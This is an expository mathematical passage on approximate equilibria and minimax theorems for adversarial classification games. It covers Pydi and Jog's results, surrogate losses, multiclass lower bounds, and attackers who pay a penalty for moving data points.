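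The two-sided definition is the appropriate one when there is no optimal attack. Pydi and Jog prove a zero gap for decision regions in a class of general metric spaces, but when the two labels are not equally common, their theorem for these spaces guarantees neither an optimal region nor an optimal attack. They note that a $\delta$-approximate pure equilibrium still exists for every positive $\delta$. This follows from the equivalence above, since losses between 0 and 1 make the value finite.

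A stricter definition for mixed strategies is the *well-supported* $\delta$-approximate equilibrium, in which every pure strategy that a player uses with positive probability must be within $\delta$ of a best response to the other player's mixture. The ordinary definition requires this only on average. Suppose the attacker has one strategy and the defender has two, with losses of 0 and 1. If the defender plays the second strategy with probability 0.01, the pair is a 0.01-approximate equilibrium, but it is not well-supported for any $\delta$ below 1, because the second strategy is worse than the first by 1.

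Every well-supported $\delta$-approximate equilibrium is an ordinary one, because if each strategy a player uses falls short by at most $\delta$, the average shortfall is also at most $\delta$. As a partial converse, if the average shortfall is at most $\delta$, then strategies that fall short by $k\delta$ or more have a total probability of at most $1/k$, since otherwise they alone would push the average above $\delta$. For example, in an ordinary 0.01-approximate equilibrium, each player uses strategies that fall short by 0.1 or more with probability at most 1/10.

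For pure strategies the two definitions are the same, because the player uses only one strategy. But attacks on a classifier still involve a similar difference between "on average" and "everywhere". Meunier and colleagues prove that an attack is an exact best response to a classifier if and only if it does the greatest possible damage at almost every data point. For an attack to be within $\delta$ of a best response, only its average damage has to be within $\delta$ of the maximum. Under the 0-1 loss, the shortfall is the proportion of data points that the attacker could have turned into errors but did not. With $\delta = 0.02$, an attack can therefore leave up to 2% of the data correctly classified when an error was possible, and those points may all belong to one recognisable group.

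### Distance from an exact equilibrium

A small $\delta$ guarantees that the payoff is close to the value, but the strategies may be far from any equilibrium. Suppose the attacker has one strategy and the defender has three, with losses of 0, 0.001 and 1. In the only equilibrium, mixed or pure, the defender plays the first strategy. Playing the second with certainty is a 0.001-approximate equilibrium, even though the defender then never plays the first.

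For any one finite game in mixed strategies, the distance does shrink with the Nash gap. Yang and colleagues use a 2012 result by Andrew Gilpin and colleagues, which says that every pair satisfies

$$\text{distance to the nearest equilibrium}\;\le\;\frac{N(a^*,b^*)}{\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant that depends on the payoff table. In the three-strategy example the distance is $\sqrt2$ and the Nash gap is 0.001, so $\kappa$ is at most about 0.0007. Changing 0.001 to something smaller makes $\kappa$ smaller still. A bound on the distance therefore requires knowledge of the game as well as of $\delta$.

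Learning algorithms can also reach a small Nash gap while staying far from equilibrium. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* analyses a learning rule in which both players gradually shift probability towards strategies that have done well, with a correction that anticipates the opponent's next move. For games with two strategies on each side and a unique equilibrium that uses all of them, the paper proves that the smallest Nash gap in the first $T$ rounds falls roughly as $1/\sqrt T$, at the same rate for all such games. It also proves that no common rate exists for the distance to equilibrium. For any number of rounds, there are games in which every pair of strategies up to that point is at least a fixed distance from equilibrium. The difficult games are those whose equilibrium gives some strategy a probability close to zero.

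For a related rule, *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) proves fast convergence to an approximate equilibrium without assuming that the exact equilibrium is unique. Its proof that the Nash gap then continues to fall geometrically to zero does assume uniqueness.

Conversely, in finite games, a pair of mixed strategies close to an equilibrium has a small Nash gap, because moving a small amount of probability changes every expected payoff only slightly. This can fail when the payoff is discontinuous. For example, if the defender chooses $a$ in $[0,1]$ and the loss is 0 at $a=0$ and 1 everywhere else, the equilibrium is at $a=0$, but $a=0.0001$ has a Nash gap of 1.

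A game may also have a δ-approximate equilibrium for every $\delta>0$ but no exact equilibrium. This happens with the loss $e^{-w}$ from the previous section, where the required $w$ grows without limit as $\delta$ tends to zero. It cannot happen when both strategy sets are compact metric spaces and $L$ is lower semicontinuous in $a$ for each $b$ and upper semicontinuous in $b$ for each $a$. Under these assumptions, let $(a_n,b_n)$ be approximate equilibria whose tolerances $\delta_n$ tend to zero.

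1. By compactness, some subsequence of the pairs converges to a pair $(a,b)$.
2. A supremum of lower semicontinuous functions is lower semicontinuous, so $W$ cannot jump up at the limit. Likewise, $S$ cannot jump down.
3. Hence $W(a)-S(b)$ is at most the limit of $2\delta_n$, which is zero. The pair $(a,b)$ has a Nash gap of zero, so it is an exact equilibrium.

### Payoffs outside zero-sum games

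The guarantee that the payoff is within $\delta$ of the value depends on the game being zero-sum. In other games, a small tolerance can allow outcomes far from those of any exact equilibrium. Roy Radner uses this to explain cartels in his 1980 paper *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*. Firms repeatedly choose how much to produce, for a fixed number of periods, and their total output determines the price. Each firm accepts a response that is close to optimal. If the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, Radner finds approximate equilibria in which a cartel survives for any given length of time. If instead there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, every approximate equilibrium is close to the competitive one.

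A simpler game shows how a small tolerance can have such a large effect. Two players choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of 100 rounds. In each round, both get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In every exact equilibrium both players defect throughout, for an average payoff of 1. Suppose instead that each cooperates until the other defects, and defects from then on. The best deviation is to defect only in the last round, which raises the deviator's average payoff by 0.01. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows an average payoff of 2. In a zero-sum game, the same tolerance can change the payoff by at most 0.01.

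### How small is small?

A tolerance $\delta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the payoffs, because multiplying every payoff by 100 multiplies $\delta$ by 100 without changing the game strategically. Markakis and Santorinaios therefore assume that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 when they define an approximate equilibrium. On that scale, every pair of strategies is a 1-approximate equilibrium, and the Nash gap is at most 1 because $W$ is at most 1 and $S$ is at least 0. The 0-1 loss of a classifier is already on this scale.

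Even then, $\delta$ may be large compared with the value. For example, if a classification game has value 0.04 and a pair of strategies is a 0.03-approximate equilibrium, the defender's worst-case loss may be as high as 0.10, two and a half times the value. The attacker is guaranteed only a loss of at least $0.04-0.06=-0.02$, which tells us nothing because losses are never negative.

In a classification game, always predicting the more common label is a simple benchmark. Its worst-case loss is the proportion of the rarer label, because no attack can change the labels. If the rarer label makes up 10% of the data, this strategy guarantees a loss of at most 0.10. The approximate equilibrium in the example does not guarantee a lower loss, although its classifier may perform much better than its guarantee. For the guarantee to improve on a constant prediction, $V+2\delta$ must be below the proportion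 of the rarer label, which here requires a tolerance below 0.03.

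## The classification game with unrestricted decision regions

If the defender may choose any decision region and the attacker any pair of nearby class distributions, the duality gap is zero in Euclidean space, and both players have optimal pure strategies. Pydi and Jog prove this without letting the defender randomise.

In their game, the defender's strategies are the measurable sets $A$, meaning sets that have a well-defined probability. The attacker's strategies are the pairs $(p_0',p_1')$ with $W_\infty(p_0,p_0')\le\varepsilon$ and $W_\infty(p_1,p_1')\le\varepsilon$. The exact definition of $W_\infty$ uses couplings. A *coupling* of $p$ and $p'$ is a joint distribution of two points $(x,x')$ in which $x$ has distribution $p$ and $x'$ has distribution $p'$. It describes one way of carrying the mass of $p$ onto $p'$. The distance is

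$$W_\infty(p,p')=\inf_{\pi}\;\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\,d(x,x'),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all couplings and the essential supremum is the largest distance, ignoring events of probability zero. For example, suppose $p$ has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and $p'$ has half at 1 and half at 2. One coupling moves everything by 1. Another leaves the mass at 1 alone and moves the rest from 0 to 2. The average distance is 1 in both cases, but the largest distance is 1 in the first and 2 in the second, so $W_\infty(p,p')=1$.

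The payoff is again the error rate on the altered data. Pydi and Jog's three minimax theorems differ in what they guarantee:

| Input space | Class proportions | Duality gap | Optimal attack | Optimal region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Any | Zero | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| With midpoints | Equal | Zero | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| With midpoints | Unequal | Zero | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

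A space has midpoints if for any two points some third point lies at half their distance from each. Every space with a norm has this property. A space in which all distinct points are at distance 1 does not. (The theorems also assume that the space is complete and separable, as nearly all spaces in applications are.)

In every row, a δ-approximate pure equilibrium still exists for each $\delta>0$. The paper's introduction states that an exact pure equilibrium exists for spaces with midpoints as well. This is correct but goes beyond what the paper's theorems state, and the arguments below supply the two missing optima.

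### Why Fan's theorem does not apply

Fan's theorem requires that for any two defender strategies, some single strategy does at least as well as their average against every attack. Decision regions do not satisfy this condition. Suppose half the data have class 0 and sit at position 0, the other half have class 1 and sit at position 2, and the budget is 1. The regions $[1,\infty)$ and $(1,\infty)$, which differ only at position 1, are then a counterexample.

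- If the attacker moves only the class 0 points to 1, the first region has a loss of 1/2 and the second has a loss of 0.
- If the attacker moves only the class 1 points to 1, the first region has a loss of 0 and the second has a loss of 1/2.

The average is 1/4 in both cases. But a single region either contains position 1 or does not, so one of the two attacks gives it a loss of at least 1/2.

Mixed strategies would restore convexity, but in this game they cannot lower the defender's worst-case loss. A defender who draws a region at random gives each input $x$ some probability $f(x)$ of receiving label 1, and the expected loss depends only on $f$. For each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, let $A_t$ be the region where $f>t$. Then the worst-case expected loss of $f$ is an average of the adversarial risks of these regions:

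$$\int_0^1 R_\varepsilon(A_t)\,dt.$$

The attacker moves a data point of class 0 to where $f$ is largest within the budget, and that largest value equals the proportion of thresholds $t$ for which the attacker can reach $A_t$. The same reasoning applies to class 1 and the complement of $A_t$. The mixture's loss is therefore the average of the losses of the regions $A_t$, so some region does at least as well as the mixture.

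In the earlier example from Meunier and colleagues, the coin flip between the two classifiers gives $f=1/2$ outside the interval from −1/2 to 1/2 and $f=0$ inside it. For thresholds below 1/2, the region $A_t$ is everything outside the interval, and its adversarial risk is 1. For higher thresholds, $A_t$ is empty, and its risk is 1/2. These risks average to 3/4, which is the coin flip's worst-case loss, so the empty region does better than the coin flip.

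This covers only the defender's side. For the duality gap to be zero, the attacker must also be able to guarantee the same loss when committing first. The usual continuity conditions fail here because the loss jumps at the edge of a decision region.

### Attacks on points and attacks on distributions

The proofs first need to connect the attacker who alters whole distributions with the attacker who moves points. The link is an identity for a single distribution $p$ and a region $A$:

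$$\sup_{W_\infty(p,p')\le\varepsilon}p'(A)=p(A^{\oplus\varepsilon}).$$

All mass that ends up in $A$ must have started within $\varepsilon$ of $A$, so the left side cannot exceed the right. The two sides are equal because the attacker can send every point of $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ to some point of $A$ within reach. Applying the identity to $p_0$ with $A$, and to $p_1$ with $A^c$, shows that the worst-case loss in the game is the adversarial risk $R_\varepsilon(A)$. Against a fixed region, the attacker therefore needs only one destination per input. But an attacker who commits first may need to split the mass at a point, as in the earlier example with data at −2, 0 and 2.

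For general losses that are upper semicontinuous in the input, Pydi and Jog show that the three kinds of attacker compared earlier give the same adversarial risk as an attacker who finds the worst point for each input.

The expanded set $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ may fail to be a Borel set (a set built from open sets by countable operations) even when $A$ is one. The paper's example starts with a Borel subset of a flat square whose projection onto a line is not Borel. Bending the square into a half-cylinder of radius $\varepsilon$ around that line places every point of the subset exactly $\varepsilon$ from its own projection. The expanded set then meets the line in the non-Borel projection, so it is not Borel either. Extending the data distributions to a larger family of sets, which includes all expansions of Borel sets, solves this problem. Pydi and Jog say that ignoring such issues has led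 to incorrect proofs in the literature.

### Pairs that can meet halfway

Let $M$ be the largest amount of class 0 mass that we can pair with an equal amount of class 1 mass so that partners are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. In a space with midpoints, the value of the game is $M$. The proof has three steps.

1. *The attacker can secure $M$.* Take a largest pairing, send both members of each pair to their midpoint, and leave all other points where they are. No point moves further than $\varepsilon$. Partners now share a position, so any region misclassifies exactly one of them, and the loss is at least $M$.
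2. *Some set accounts for the unpaired mass.* Class 1 points in a set $C$ can have partners only in $C^{\oplus2\varepsilon}$. If $C$ holds more class 1 mass than $C^{\oplus2\varepsilon}$ holds class 0 mass, the surplus must stay unpaired. Strassen's theorem, which Pydi and Jog extend to unequal class proportions, says that this is the only obstacle: the unpaired class 1 mass, $w_1-M$, is the supremum of the surplus over all sets $C$.
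3. *The defender can approach $M$.* Choose $C$ with a surplus close to that supremum, and let $A=C^{\oplus\varepsilon}$. Class 1 points in $C$ are safe, because every position the attacker can move them to lies in $A$. Class 0 points are at risk only if they lie within $2\varepsilon$ of $C$. The adversarial risk is therefore at most $w_1-w_1p_1(C)+w_0p_0(C^{\oplus2\varepsilon})$, which is close to $M$.

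The lower value is therefore at least $M$ and the upper value at most $M$, so both equal $M$ by the max-min inequality. Pydi and Jog prove the extended version of Strassen's theorem using linear programming. For finitely many points, finding the largest pairing is a linear program. Its dual has an optimal solution in which every variable is 0 or 1, and this solution describes a set. They then approximate general distributions by finite ones.

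For equal class proportions they write the same result as a chain of equalities. Let $D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)$ be the smallest probability, over all couplings, that two coupled points are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. This is an optimal transport cost that charges 1 for every pair beyond the threshold and nothing for the others. Then

$$\inf_A R_\varepsilon(A)=\tfrac12\big[1-D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)\big]=\tfrac12\Big[1-\min_{p_0',p_1'}D_{TV}(p_0',p_1')\Big].$$

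The minimum is over the attacker's strategies, and $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the share of the two distributions that cannot be paired at the same position. The lowest possible error rate for telling two equally common distributions apart is $(1 - D_{TV})/2$, so the last expression is the lower value. The second equality holds because the attacker can move two points to the same position if and only if they start at most $2\varepsilon$ apart.

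As an example of pairing when the classes differ in size, suppose five equally likely points lie on a line, with class 0 at 0, 1 and 6 and class 1 at 2 and 9, and the budget is 1. Only the class 1 point at 2 can be paired, with either the point at 0 or the point at 1, so the value is 1/5. An optimal defender labels the interval from 8 to 10 as class 1 and everything else as class 0, which misclassifies only the point at 2. Protecting that point would expose the points at 0 and 1, for a loss of 2/5. An optimal attacker moves the points at 1 and 2 to 1.5.

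#### Why the formula needs midpoints

Pydi and Jog state the first equality in the chain for every complete separable metric space, but it can fail if the space lacks midpoints. Suppose the space consists of two points at distance 1, with class 0 at one and class 1 at the other, in equal proportions, and $\varepsilon=1/2$. The attacker cannot move anything, so the defender can achieve a risk of 0. But the two points are not more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so $D_\varepsilon=0$ and the formula gives 1/2.

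Steps 2 and 3 use only the triangle inequality, so without midpoints the formula still gives an upper bound on the optimal risk. Step 1 needs only that any two points within $2\varepsilon$ of each other have some point within $\varepsilon$ of both, which is a weaker property than having midpoints. Images with whole-number pixel values have this property if the distance is the largest change to any pixel value and the budget $\varepsilon$ is a whole number, such as 8.

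### Existence of an optimal region

In Euclidean space, Pydi and Jog use a different proof, based on the function $v(A)=p(A^{\oplus\varepsilon})$. It satisfies

$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\le v(A)+v(B),$$

which, together with some continuity conditions, makes it a *2-alternating capacity*. The inequality holds because expanding a union gives the union of the expansions, while expanding an intersection gives at most the intersection of the expansions. For example, if $A=[0,1]$, $B=[2,3]$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the expansions $[-1,2]$ and $[1,4]$ overlap in $[1,2]$, even though $A$ and $B$ do not overlap at all. The right-hand side counts the overlap twice and the left-hand side counts it once.

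Peter Huber and Volker Strassen studied such capacities in 1973 to find statistical tests that work when the true distributions are known only approximately. They proved that two sets of distributions described by 2-alternating capacities contain a pair that is hardest to tell apart, and that the best test for this pair has the lowest worst-case error. In the classification game, this pair is an optimal attack and the test is an optimal region. The proof of the continuity condition for shrinking closed sets uses the fact that bounded sequences in Euclidean space have convergent subsequences, which is not true in some infinite-dimensional spaces.

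However, the inequality implies that an optimal region exists in every complete separable space. Adding the contributions of the two classes shows that the adversarial risk also satisfies the inequality. Suppose the risks of $A$ and $B$ exceed the infimum by at most $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The risk of $A\cap B$ is at least the infimum, so the risk of $A\cup B$ exceeds the infimum by at most $\alpha+\beta$. Let $A_1,A_2,\dots$ be regions where the risk of $A_n$ exceeds the infimum by at most $2^{-n}$.

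1. The union of all regions from $A_n$ onwards has a risk at most $2^{1-n}$ above the infimum. The finite unions have this bound, and it carries over to the limit because the expansion of a growing union is the union of the expansions.
2. As $n$ increases, these unions shrink to the set $A^*$ of points that belong to infinitely many of the $A_n$. Their complements grow, so the class 1 term converges by the same argument, and the class 0 term can only fall.
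3. The risk of $A^*$ is therefore at most the infimum, so $A^*$ is optimal.

Pydi and Jog prove, as part of their extension of Strassen's theorem, that a largest pairing exists. The halfway construction therefore gives an optimal attack for any class proportions. By the equivalence theorem, the game then has an exact pure equilibrium on every complete separable space with midpoints.

The Euclidean theorem may also not cover every data distribution. Pydi and Jog allow all Lebesgue measurable regions, including every set of zero volume, and a distribution without a density may not assign all such sets a probability. For instance, every subset of a line segment in the plane has zero area, but some subsets have no well-defined length, so the uniform distribution on the segment cannot assign them a probability. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for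 Binary Classification*, read the theorem as a result for data with densities. They prove the same result for general data, with an optimal region that is a Borel set.

### Two normal distributions

Suppose both classes are equally common and normally distributed with variance 1, class 0 with mean −1 and class 1 with mean +1. Without an attack, the best region is $A=(0,\infty)$. Its error rate is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1, which is 0.159.

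With a budget of 0.5, the same region forms a pure equilibrium with the attack that shifts class 0 right by 0.5 and class 1 left by 0.5, moving their means to −0.5 and +0.5.

- *No attack does more damage to $A$.* A class 0 point can become an error only if it starts above −0.5, which has probability 0.309. By symmetry, the probability is the same for class 1. The adversarial risk of $A$ is therefore 0.309, and the shift achieves it.
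- *No region does better against the shift.* After the shift, the density of class 1 divided by that of class 0 is $e^x$, which exceeds 1 exactly when $x>0$. Labelling positive inputs as class 1 is therefore optimal, with an error rate of 0.309.

The boundary stays at 0, but the value rises from 0.159 to 0.309. The transport formula agrees: the total variation distance between the shifted distributions is 0.383, and half of $1-0.383$ is 0.309. Other budgets give:

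| Budget ε | Class means after the attack | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 and +1 | 0.159 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 and +0.75 | 0.227 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 and +0.5 | 0.309 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 and +0.25 | 0.401 |
| 1 or more | Both 0 | 0.500 |

Not every best response to $A$ is an optimal attack. Suppose the attacker shifts only the class 0 points between −0.5 and 0 and the class 1 points between 0 and 0.5, each by 0.5 across the boundary. This also raises the loss of $A$ to 0.309. But the altered data have only class 0 points between 0 and 0.5 and only class 1 points between −0.5 and 0. A defender who sees this attack can swap the predicted labels on these two intervals and reduce the error rate to 0.067, less than half the rate without an attack. The full shift prevents this because class 1 stays more likely at every positive input and class 0 at every negative one.

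### Surrogate losses and transferable attacks

A minimax theorem for the 0-1 loss does not cover the continuous substitute, or *surrogate*, that training minimises. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, extend the result. The defender now chooses a score $f(x)$ for every input, with positive scores meaning class 1, and the payoff is

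$$w_1\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p_1'}\big[\phi(f(x))\big]+w_0\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p_0'}\big[\phi(-f(x))\big].$$

If the loss $\phi$ is non-negative, lower semicontinuous and non-increasing, and tends to 0 as the score goes to infinity, then the duality gap is zero and both players have optimal strategies. The defender may need infinite scores, for the same reason as in the earlier example with loss $e^{-w}$.

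Surprisingly, $\phi$ does not have to be convex. The proof replaces the two losses $\phi(f(x))$ and $\phi(-f(x))$ with separate functions $h_1(x)$ and $h_0(x)$. These must satisfy

$$\eta h_1(x)+(1-\eta)h_0(x)\ge C_\phi^*(\eta)\quad\text{for every }\eta\text{ in }[0,1],$$

where $C_\phi^*(\eta)$ is the lowest expected loss at an input that has class 1 with probability $\eta$. The relaxed problem is convex even if $\phi$ is not, so the Fenchel–Rockafellar theorem, an extension of linear programming duality to convex functions, gives a zero gap for it. The last part of the proof shows that relaxing the problem does not lower its value.

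The paper also gives a test for optimality, which it calls complementary slackness. A score function $f^*$ and an attack $(p_0^*,p_1^*)$ are both optimal if and only if:

- the attack does as much damage to $f^*$ in each class as any attack within the budget;
- at almost every altered input, $f^*$ has the lowest expected loss, given how likely each class is there.

These conditions mean that the two strategies are best responses to each other. For the exponential loss $\phi(s)=e^{-s}$ and the two normal distributions with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the same shift and the scores $f(x)=x/2$ satisfy both. The scores increase with $x$, so moving class 1 points left and class 0 points right by the full budget increases the loss the most. After the shift, class 1 is $e^x$ times as likely as class 0, and $x/2$ is the best score for that ratio. The value is $e^{-1/8}\approx0.88$, compared with 0.61 without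 an attack.

Frank and Niles-Weed use the theorem to explain *transfer attacks*, in which inputs altered to cause errors in one network also cause errors in another. Since strategies from different equilibria of a zero-sum game are interchangeable, every optimal attack is a best response to every optimal score function. Some optimal attacks do not depend on the choice of $\phi$. This suggests that adversarial examples reflect the data distribution more than any particular model.

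The argument extends to nearly optimal networks. An optimal attack causes a loss of at least the value $V$ against every network. So if a network's worst-case loss is at most $V+\delta$, no attack can beat the optimal one by more than $\delta$ against that network. However, practical transfer attacks usually start from the weaknesses of one network, and such an attack need not be optimal in the game, as the partial shift above shows. Many of the networks they fool also had no adversarial training and may be far from optimal. Frank and Niles-Weed describe computing optimal attacks as an open problem.

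A zero gap for the surrogate does not ensure that minimising it also minimises errors. Frank and Niles-Weed show in their 2023 paper that this implication holds for every data distribution exactly when

$$\inf_s\tfrac12\big[\phi(s)+\phi(-s)\big]<\phi(0).$$

No convex loss satisfies this condition. In the paper's counterexample, both classes are uniformly distributed over the same ball, and the attacker can move any point of the ball to any other. If the score is $1/n$ at the centre and $-1/n$ everywhere else, the adversarial surrogate risk approaches $\phi(0)$, the optimal value for a convex loss, as $n$ grows. But the attacker can always move a point to where the score has the wrong sign, so the error rate under attack stays at 1, while a constant prediction achieves 1/2.

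Such failures occur only with special data. According to *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, if the data have a density, the usual convex losses work if and only if some optimal attack leaves almost no inputs at which both classes are equally likely. The normal distributions meet this condition when $\varepsilon=0.5$, because the classes are equally likely only at 0. They don't meet it when $\varepsilon\ge1$, because every optimal attack then makes the two classes identical.

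The same paper bounds how quickly errors fall with the surrogate risk. If, under an optimal attack, the probability of class 1 differs from 1/2 by at least $\alpha$ at almost every altered input, the excess error rate is at most

$$\frac{1}{\phi(0)-C_\phi^*(\tfrac12-\alpha)}$$

times the excess surrogate risk. For the exponential loss and $\alpha=0.3$, this factor is 5. The normal example has no positive $\alpha$, since the class probabilities approach 1/2 near the boundary, so it needs the paper's more general bound, which depends on the data distribution.

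### More than two classes

With three or more classes, a zero gap may require randomized classifiers. Suppose three equally common classes sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 2, and the adversary's budget is 1.1. The adversary can move points from any two classes to the midpoint between their corners, but no position is within 1.1 of all three corners.

A classifier that gives one definite label to each input can protect at most one class, so its worst-case error rate is at least 2/3. An attacker who commits first can guarantee an error rate of only 1/2, by sending half of each class to the midpoint of each adjacent side, which leaves a gap of 1/6. A classifier closes this gap if it chooses between two labels with equal probability wherever both classes can reach, because its error rate is then at most 1/2. The threshold argument for two classes has no analogue here.

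For this reason, García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, let the defender choose any function from inputs to label probabilities. For the 0-1 loss they start from an earlier result that expresses the value through a common cover of the classes. The attacker alters the weighted class distributions $\mu_i$ into $\tilde\mu_i$ within the budget, and $\lambda$ is a measure that is at least as large as every $\tilde\mu_i$ everywhere. The value is then

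$$1-\inf\big\{\lambda(\mathcal X):\ \tilde\mu_i\le\lambda\ \text{for every class } i\big\},$$

where $\lambda(\mathcal X)$ is the total mass of $\lambda$. The smallest possible cover has the mass of the most common class at each position, so its total mass is the accuracy of the best classifier for that attack. In the triangle, each of the three midpoints holds 1/6 from each of two classes. The cover has mass $3\cdot\frac16=\frac12$, and the value is 1/2.

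The new results cover general convex losses, including cross-entropy. For cross-entropy, the strict limits $\tilde\mu_i\le\lambda$ become a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The attacker tries to make the label as uncertain as possible for someone who sees the altered input. In the triangle, the optimal attack leaves two equally likely labels at every altered input, so the value is $\ln2\approx0.69$. With a budget of at least 1.16, the attacker can move all three classes to the centre, and the value rises to $\ln3\approx1.10$.

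These values are lower bounds on the adversarial risk of every classifier on the same data, including every neural network, because a network is one of the functions the defender could have chosen. Computing the bound for a finite data set is a finite convex optimisation problem, unlike training a network, which is not convex. If there are too many combinations of classes, one can ignore interactions among more than a few classes at a time. The result is still a valid lower bound but may be below the true value. For example, considering only pairs in the triangle gives 1/2 for the 0-1 loss even when all three classes can meet and the true value is 2/3.

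### Regularisation and finite samples

Another line of work treats the attack as a penalty on the decision boundary. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (Bungert and Schmitt, 2026) builds on the fact that the adversarial risk of a two-class classifier is its ordinary risk plus $\varepsilon$ times a *nonlocal total variation*, which measures how much the classifier's output changes within distance $\varepsilon$ of the data. For a decision region, the added term is the share of all points that are correctly classified but that the attacker can push across the boundary. In the normal example with $\varepsilon=0.5$, this share is 0.150, which raises the risk from 0.159 to 0.309.

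Bungert and Schmitt express the penalty as a maximum over *random walks*, which assign each data point a random destination within the budget. For continuous classifiers, an optimal random walk exists. For classifiers that may be discontinuous, their formula uses attacks with densities, and usually no such attack is optimal. This does not contradict Pydi and Jog, whose attacker can also concentrate mass on single points.

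In practice, one computes the value from a sample rather than the true distributions. On average, the sample value is at most the true value, because the best classifier for a sample does at least as well on that sample as the best classifier for the population. The difference can be large. If no two sampled points from different classes lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, the sample value is 0, even when the classes overlap in the population.

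Kim and Kwon describe the random error in the sample value with two central limit theorems, again for an attacker who pays a cost for moving mass. The first shows that the sample value is approximately normally distributed around its own mean, which may differ from the true value. The second is centred on the true value but requires smoothing the problem first. The variance includes terms that link the classes, because a sample with more points of one class has fewer of the others.

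The theorems require the dual problem to have a unique solution. For two classes, Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness when both distributions have densities and each occupies a connected region, though in one special case the solution is unique only up to an additive constant. They also prove that optimal classifiers and attacks computed from samples converge to optimal ones for the population.

The proofs rely on the attacker's cost being regular, but a strict budget makes the cost jump at distance $\varepsilon$. A small change in the data can then make the value jump too. For example, with equal amounts of class 0 at position 0 and class 1 at position 2, and a budget of $\varepsilon = 1$, the value is 1/2, but it drops to 0 if class 1 moves to 2.001.

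## Classification games without a pure equilibrium

The two-class game has a pure equilibrium when the defender may choose any decision region and the attacker can move points within the budget without penalty. If moving points is penalised, or the defender may use only certain classifiers, the equilibrium can disappear and the defender can have a reason to randomise. This is why some papers recommend randomised classifiers while others prove that two-class problems do not need them.

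### An attacker who pays to move points

Pinot and colleagues subtract a penalty from the attacker's payoff:

$$L_\lambda(A,\phi)=L(A,\phi)-\lambda\,\Omega(\phi),\qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

Here $\phi$ is a rule that sends each labelled input to one new position within $\varepsilon$, $L$ is the error rate on the altered data, and $\Omega$ measures how much the attacker moves. They study two penalties:

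- The *mass penalty* is the proportion of data points that the attacker moves. It could represent a limit on how often the attacker can query the classifier.
- The *norm penalty* is the average distance that the attacker moves a point.

The game is still zero-sum, so the attacker's penalty reduces the defender's loss. A real defender gains nothing from this penalty, but this doesn't affect the equilibria, because the penalty for a given attack is the same for every classifier and so doesn't change which classifier is best against that attack.

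Pinot and colleagues prove that the game has no pure equilibrium under either penalty. For the mass penalty, they start with any decision region $A$ and the attacker's best response to it.

1. Moving a point costs $\lambda$. It gains 1 if a correct label becomes wrong, and nothing otherwise. Since $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, the attacker moves a point exactly when its label is correct and the attacker can flip it.
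2. Consider the strip of $A$ that lies within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. The classifier labels every class 1 point in the strip correctly, and the attacker can push each of them across the boundary. The attacker therefore moves all of them out.
3. Class 0 points in the strip are already errors, so the attacker leaves them there.
4. The paper assumes that both classes occur everywhere in the input space. After the attack, the strip therefore contains class 0 points but no class 1 points.
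5. The defender would now do better by labelling the strip 0, so $A$ is not a best response to the attack.

The norm penalty leads to the same result. The paper assumes that $\varepsilon$ is at most 1, so the penalty for moving a point is less than the 1 the attacker gains from an error. The attacker moves each vulnerable point only as far as the boundary, where any point counts as an error, and the strip again loses all its class 1 points.

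The argument does not cover constant classifiers, which give every input the same label and so have no boundary and no strip. Suppose both classes have the same distribution of inputs and class 1 makes up 90% of the data. If the defender always answers 1 and the attacker leaves the data alone, the error rate is 0.1 and neither player can do better. This is a pure equilibrium, although the data satisfy the paper's assumptions. When the input space is a full Euclidean space, the theorem holds if no constant classifier is optimal on the unaltered data.

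#### Is the unpenalised equilibrium pathological?

Pinot and colleagues call the equilibrium of the unpenalised game pathological. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, the attacker shifts every point towards the boundary, including points that are already misclassified and points too far from it to cross. They argue that a real attacker would not bother. For an autonomous car, the attacker would have to alter every image the camera might receive on any trip.

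But the standard definition of adversarial risk also puts no penalty on the attacker's moves, because it measures what could happen rather than predicting what an attacker will do. The seemingly pointless moves also keep the defender from relabeling the strip. Moves in a mixed equilibrium can serve the same purpose. In the guarding game, when the defender picks a side by flipping a fair coin, the attacker does as well by always attacking the left as by randomizing, but the defender would then always guard the left.

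A penalty makes sense for predicting how a particular attacker will behave. The unpenalised game seems better for a guarantee, because a defender rarely knows the attacker's costs.

### The old equilibrium survives approximately

When $\lambda$ is small, the two theorems disagree less than they seem to. In the normal example with a budget of 0.5 and no penalty, the region $(0,\infty)$ and the full shift form an equilibrium with a loss of 0.309. The mass penalty changes the players' incentives as follows:

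- *The defender still cannot gain by deviating.* The shift moves every point, so the penalty is $\lambda$ for every region, and $(0,\infty)$ is still the best one.
- *The attacker can gain $0.85\lambda$.* The shift now pays $0.309-\lambda$. Moving only the points that can cross the boundary, which are 0.150 of the data, causes the same errors and pays $0.309-0.150\lambda$.

The pair is therefore a $0.85\lambda$-approximate equilibrium. With $\lambda=0.01$, neither player can gain more than 0.0085.

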